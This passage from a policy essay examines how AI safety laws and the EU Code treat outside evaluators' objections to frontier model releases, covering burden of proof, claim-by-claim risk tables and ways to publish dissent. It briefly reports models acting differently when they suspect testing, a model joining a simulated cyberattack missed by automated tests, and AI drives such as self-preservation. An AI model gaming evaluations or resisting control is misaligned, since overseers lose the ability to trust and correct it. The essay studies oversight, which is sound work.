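There are some ways around this. The company has to include her report only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and if she had raised her doubts in a meeting, there might be no report to include. The company might also say only that it "considered" her input. The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential, so the public and California's attorney general might not find out what the office knew.

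Independent evaluators have stronger rights to publish their findings if they test a model after its release rather than before. The Code requires developers to give some of them free access to models already on the market, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed. Developers may not retaliate against these evaluators for publishing their findings, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The evaluators must follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential user data. The Code oddly gives its clearest protection for publishing criticism to people whose criticism comes too late to affect the release. An evaluator hired before release can publish her findings only as far as her contract allows.

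### Why nobody has to answer her

Under the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, the developer reaches its own conclusion and publishes it. The state can punish a company for failing to publish, misleading people or breaking its own framework, but it does not decide whether the model is safe enough to release. Under licensing, the company would have to persuade an official before releasing the model. Because the company would bear the burden of proof, the evaluator's complaint that the evidence is missing would be a good reason to refuse approval. Under a transparency law, the attorney general has to prove a violation, and a poorly supported conclusion is not in itself a violation.

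From January 2027, no large developer may operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement, which identifies the company's owners, offices and contacts. This rule resembles licensing, but neither law lets officials reject a statement because they think a model is dangerous.

Without a government decision, there is also no official file. In the grazing case, the experts' draft was in the administrative record, so the judges could read the warnings that managers had deleted. When the FDA approves a new kind of drug, it must publish how it resolved its reviewers' disagreements. California does not approve models, so the evaluator's letter stays with the company unless someone leaks it or sues.

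The EU's system is somewhere in between. An official is supposed to receive the objection, but the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable and does not have to wait for a reply. Whether the AI Office replies will depend partly on its staffing. In July 2025, the experts who led drafting of the safety chapter supported a call to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They wrote that its employees "constantly have to meet urgent deadlines".

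Licensing would give somebody a reason to deal with the evaluator's objection before the release instead of after it, but it would not guarantee her a good answer either. Hopenfeld waited almost a decade for a proper review at the NRC, which licenses all commercial power reactors in the United States. A licensing agency can also often use the deliberative process privilege to keep its own staff's objections private.

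### Making developers disclose reservations

Lawmakers have considered stronger requirements and dropped them. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 describes a version that required annual outside audits starting only in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), which assessed the bill that August, lists published audit summaries among the bill's requirements. The final law does not require audits, and New York also removed an audit requirement from its bill.

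Of the three states, Illinois therefore comes closest to making auditors' reservations public, because it requires "material deviations" to be published. That requirement would still miss most of the disputes between METR and Anthropic. METR mainly argued that Anthropic's evidence didn't support its claims, and a company can follow its procedures and still reason badly. California's abandoned audits would have had the same limitation, because they were meant to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols.

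A legislature could fill this gap with a short addition to the existing rules on summaries. Besides describing how far outside evaluators were involved, a developer would have to say whether any of them disputed its conclusion, on what grounds, and how it responded. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks companies to encourage something similar, and Anthropic's policy already requires it of formal external reviewers, but both are voluntary.

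The most serious objection to requiring companies to disclose disagreement is that it could discourage them from hiring outside evaluators. The state laws don't require a developer to have outsiders check its risk conclusions before release, so a company that didn't hire any would have no disagreements to report. The EU's Code largely deals with this problem. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is already proven comparably safe or they can't find any after reasonable efforts. A state that adopted the disclosure rule without a similar requirement might end up with fewer outside reviews.

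Companies could also choose evaluators who seldom object. Illinois's ban on tying an auditor's pay to the result helps a little, but the developer still picks the auditor and can replace it the next year. A shortage of qualified firms, which worried California's legislators, would make it harder to insist on independent ones.

Some disagreements are too minor to be worth publishing. METR considered most of the issues it first raised about Anthropic's pilot report to be minor. A rule could cover only objections that cast real doubt on the main conclusion or a claim it rests on, but the evaluator would have to decide which objections qualify. If the developer decided, the developer in the invented case might classify the evaluator's objection as a minor comment.

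New York may be able to make developers disclose evaluators' objections without passing a new law. The RAISE Act lets the office that enforces it consider further publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency, and this one would seem to qualify. But a developer might argue in court that legislators who removed audits from the bill did not mean to let officials bring back outside criticism by regulation.

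## The view that the effect depends on how dissent is published

People who hold the third position think that how dissent is published matters more than whether it is published. If a law forced a developer to publish an outside evaluator's objection, a single line saying that one reviewer disagreed would worry readers without helping anyone improve the tests. A page that named the disputed claim and gave the evaluator's reasons and the company's reply might lead to better tests before the release.

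People who hold this view would set five conditions. First, readers need to know what pool the assessors came from. A group of 22 ice-sheet specialists showed planners how widely informed people differed, while five skeptics picked by the energy secretary showed almost nothing about the range of opinion in their field. Second, the objection should name the disputed claim. When the NRC backed away from one risk figure, a headline described the study as discredited, but Hopenfeld's reviewers could uphold his point about iodine and still reject his criticism of the voltage rule. Third, the dissenter should give reasons, as the FDA's statistician did in the case of aducanumab, which doctors and insurers later had to judge for themselves. Fourth, someone should have to answer the objection. The Bureau of Land Management lost in court after deleting its experts' warnings instead of rebutting them.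 Fifth, the answer should come before the decision. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports mostly appeared when the models were already in use.

The aducanumab case fits this view poorly. The statistician's objection was public, specific and well explained seven months before the approval, and senior officials debated it, yet the FDA approved the drug. A defender could reply that the agency published its answer to the objection only after the approval. That may be right, but with five conditions to choose from, a defender can nearly always find one that failed. To test the view fairly, researchers would have to rate each case on the conditions before looking at its outcome. They would also have to allow for the possibility that careful agencies meet all five and would have made good decisions anyway.

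Some recent proposals for AI include several of these conditions. Apollo Research wants embedded evaluators to verify or falsify a developer's individual safety claims and report the results publicly. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer publish which recommendations it will adopt and how it plans to do so, and explain why it rejects any important ones. They want evaluators to report at least quarterly, but a quarterly report can still arrive after a release.

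### What a claim-by-claim table adds

Imagine a regulator that will license an AI model only if a skilled attacker would have less than a 1 in 100 chance of getting serious help from it with a biological weapon. For that to happen, the model must have the dangerous ability and the attacker must get past its safeguards:

risk = chance of the ability × chance that the safeguards fail if the model has it

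Three assessors give their estimates.

| Assessor | Model has the ability | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Baker | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Chen | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Adams and Baker vote to approve the model, and Chen votes to refuse. The regulator's next options depend on how much of this table it sees.

| What the regulator sees | What it learns | Which test it would order |
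|---|---|---|
| "The panel finds the risk acceptable" | The official conclusion | Probably none |
| A vote of 2 to 1 | Somebody objects, for an unknown reason | Perhaps a general second review |
| The three totals | Chen's estimate is 20 times the others and four times the limit | Either kind, because the source of the gap is unclear |
| The claim-by-claim table | The whole gap is about the safeguards | A trial attack on the safeguards |

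The totals are less informative than they look. Chen could also have reached 0.04 by being certain that the model had the ability and estimating the probability of safeguard failure at 0.04. In that case, the regulator would have had more reason to test the ability.

With the full table, it can hire 20 teams to attack the safeguards. The chance that every team fails is 82 percent if Adams and Baker are right and about 1 percent if Chen is right, so 20 failures would favor the lower estimate by about 70 to 1. Four successes, the number expected if Chen is right, would almost rule out the lower estimate. Real evidence would be weaker, because teams that know the same tricks tend to fail together.

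The regulator should still consider the ability, even though the assessors agree about it. All three think there is an 80 percent chance that the model lacks it. If a test could prove that, the argument over safeguards would no longer matter, so a cheap and conclusive test of the ability should come first. But a failure to find the ability is much easier to explain away than a successful attack on the safeguards, because the testers may not have tried hard enough or the model may have hidden it.

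A claim-by-claim table can also expose disagreement on a unanimous panel. Suppose Baker had put the ability at 0.01 and safeguard failure at 0.2. Baker's total would still be 0.002, the same as Adams's, and both would vote to approve. But if Adams is right about the ability and Baker is right about the safeguards, the risk is 0.04, well over the limit.

Real safety cases have many more steps. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small piece of an argument about cyberattacks that has seven components. Assuming the components are independent and all must hold, 95 percent confidence in the conclusion requires 99.3 percent confidence in each one. If an assessor were only 90 percent confident in one component, confidence in the conclusion would fall to about 86 percent.

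Barrett and colleagues found such numbers hard to justify, though estimating them could improve a safety case. They suggest ranking doubts by how much each would damage the argument, how likely it is to be correct, and how much effort it would take to resolve. A regulator with a long list of published objections could rank them the same way to decide which to investigate first.

### Who has to prove what

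The imaginary regulator refuses a license until it is satisfied that the model is safe, so Chen's objection is a good reason to wait. Suppose instead that the model is already on sale, and the government must prove that the risk exceeds 1 in 100 before withdrawing it. With the same estimates, the company's lawyers can quote Adams and Baker, and Chen's opinion alone probably won't be enough.

According to the burden-of-proof argument, published dissent favors caution if a developer must prove safety to get approval, but it favors delay if a government must prove harm before restricting anything.

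One objection is that dissenters do not always want more caution. Some think the official view is too cautious, as did the five people who wrote the Energy Department's climate report. Allowing for both types of dissenter gives four situations.

| Rule | Dissenter thinks the official view is too lax | Dissenter thinks the official view is too cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Developer must prove safety | May stop or delay an approval | Seldom wins an approval alone, but helps the developer appeal |
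| Government must prove harm | Seldom justifies a restriction alone | May stop or delay a restriction |

The objection is correct, and the argument needs a small correction. The burden of proof determines which dissenters have the most influence, but the amount of proof required also matters. Courts upheld the EPA's endangerment finding against skeptics' challenges partly because the law did not require certainty.

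Frontier AI is now closer to the rule in the bottom row, since developers in the United States and the EU can release a model without an official's approval. Anthropic's policy requires the company to argue that its risks are low, but Anthropic also judges whether the argument succeeds. When METR (2026) found that one of the company's reports did not adequately support its conclusion, nobody had a legal duty to respond. But if a legislature proposed a new restriction, a developer could oppose it by citing an assessor who thought the dangers were exaggerated.

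Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* considers how much the burden of proof could matter when evidence is scarce and companies control most of it. If developers must show that their models are safe, the public will conclude that "the AI companies can't argue for safety", which sounds like a reason to pause. Without that requirement, the public could take the same evidence to mean that "there's no compelling evidence for risks", which sounds like permission to continue.

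The post's author agrees that the burden should fall on developers, but expects developers to write bad safety cases and doubts that a bad one would persuade anybody to stop them. Researchers whose job is to argue that a model is safe may also be less inclined to look for signs that it isn't. The author therefore prefers a risk report that collects evidence on both sides and includes comments from outside reviewers. Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case already requires engineers to look for hazards from the start of development, and that much work on AI safety cases has neglected this.

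The author is right that a failed safety case has little force today. A licensing law would change that, whichever document it required developers to submit. Without such a law, publishing more objections like METR's will probably improve developers' reports more than it restrains their releases.

### What may not carry over to AI

The NRC and the FDA choose who sits on their panels, whereas AI developers mostly choose their own reviewers and decide what those reviewers can see. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites research on early audits, in which the developer often chose and paid the supposedly external assessor and set the scope, and might have been able to veto the publication of negative results. Charnock and colleagues add that a developer that controls when reviewers are invited may invite them when it expects favorable findings.

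Anthropic says companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Both companies had publicly endorsed evaluators' editorial independence in September. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought they got less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

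Redwood Research suggests opening some places to any group that meets published criteria, such as paying a large deposit, collecting signatures or being nominated by a government. This would bring in people with a wider range of views and make it harder for a developer to avoid its critics. The shortage of qualified people is a bigger obstacle. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts only a small number of specialized private evaluators and a few government agencies. A strict rule against conflicts of interest would shrink that pool further and might exclude the people who best understand a developer's systems.

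AI also changes faster than the technologies in the earlier cases. A reactor may run for decades, so an objection that takes a year to resolve still matters. Anthropic had announced a newer model by the time METR published its review of Claude Opus 4.6's ability to automate research. Developers change a model's tools and monitoring after deploying it. Charnock and colleagues therefore favor evaluators who stay permanently, much as the NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant.

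Naming the disputed claim also helps here. If Chen doubts that the safeguards can recognize a disguised request, and the next model has the same safeguards, the objection applies to that model too. A 2 to 1 vote on the old model would be a poor guide to the new one.

Further tests may not settle a dispute if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason outsiders need to examine more than the finished model. Charnock and colleagues report that the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned possible evaluation rose from 2 percent to more than 20 percent during one part of its training. They also describe an Anthropic model that tended strongly to join a simulated cyberattack, though the company's automated tests had not detected severe misalignment.

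Two assessors could see a model pass the same test and disagree about whether it was safe or behaved well only because it was being tested. Repeating the test would not settle their disagreement. A regulator could ask each assessor to write down beforehand what result would change their mind. If no feasible result would, the regulator should say so publicly instead of promising that more testing will resolve the matter.

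Some AI experts disagree about what sort of thing they are assessing. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, whose answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, while those in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The table shows how strongly three groups agreed with two of the survey's statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

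| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The survey is small, and only about a tenth of the people Field emailed responded. Those most interested in safety may have been more likely to answer. The safety researchers' averages probably come from seven people, since every figure in their column of the full results is a multiple of one-seventh. Even so, the gap suggests that whoever picks the assessors can greatly influence the verdict.

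Field thinks some of the skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Participants who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, so their worry may explain their familiarity with the term.

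Participants also read a short article, chosen at random from four, and their views barely moved. One article is a weak test of persuasion, but the result gives some reason to doubt that publishing reasons will bring assessors together. If Chen believes that capable models tend to resist control and Adams thinks of them as ordinary software, they may give different numbers for almost every claim about how future models will behave. The regulator can at least add a separate line to the table for that assumption, so that readers don't mistake one deep disagreement for many technical ones.

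In the same survey, however, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Assessors with different assumptions might therefore agree that a particular safeguard needs testing, even if they would never agree on the total risk.

### Four ways to release an objection

Suppose Chen's objection includes a description of the disguised requests that get past the safeguards. The regulator could release it in four ways.

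| Format | Who can check the objection | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone | May help attackers or rival developers |
| Public summary with a confidential annex | Anyone can see the disputed claim, and approved reviewers can see the evidence | Readers must trust whoever decides what stays secret |
| Delayed release | Officials now, everyone else later | The model may be obsolete by then |
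| Disclosure to the regulator only | Officials | Outsiders cannot tell whether officials ignored it |

Full publication is best for objections that would not help an attacker, such as a complaint that a survey was badly worded, but publishing Chen's list of requests in full would be reckless. A regulator should have to explain why a particular detail is dangerous before withholding it.

The regulator could publish Chen's estimate and general reasons in a public summary and keep the requests secret in a confidential annex. METR's November assessment of Anthropic was a partial trial of this format. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered, and much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who knew only that this evidence existed could not judge whether METR had interpreted it well.

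How well the format works depends on who controls the annex. In November, Anthropic decided what to redact. Charnock and colleagues would let developers remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavorable, and would have evaluators state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. This is a good rule, but it won't end disputes over redactions, because trade secrets can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk, as Reuters reports.

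To discourage secrecy, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers publishing at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, should list their safety claims and the evidence for each. If publishing the evidence would be dangerous, an independent panel could check it in confidence. Researchers who refused even that would have to weaken the claim and could not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

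A regulator could adopt the same rule. A company could withhold its evidence from everyone, but it could not then use that evidence to get a license. Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that the few qualified reviewers often have ties to the developers. They would limit the panel to unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI institutes, and bar anyone who had worked with the authors in the past five years.

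Publishing a dissent late works well when it concerns a weakness that the developer can fix. The regulator should set the publication date at the start, or the developer will have a reason to delay the fix. Even a few months' wait could make the dissent useless for judging the model, though other developers might still learn from it.

Telling only the regulator does the most to protect assessors from public pressure. Private objections worked for the wildlife agencies' staff, but Hopenfeld waited years for an answer to his. Private objections are especially weak for AI in the United States, where an official who received Chen's objection might have no power to act on it.

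For most serious objections to an AI model's safety, the summary with an annex seems the best default, provided the regulator and at least one reviewer the developer did not choose can read the annex. In Chen's case, the regulator could publish the table of estimates before deciding on the license and announce that 20 teams will attack the safeguards. It would keep the disguised requests in the annex until the developer had blocked them. It could later publish the teams' results and Chen's account of whether they had changed her estimate.
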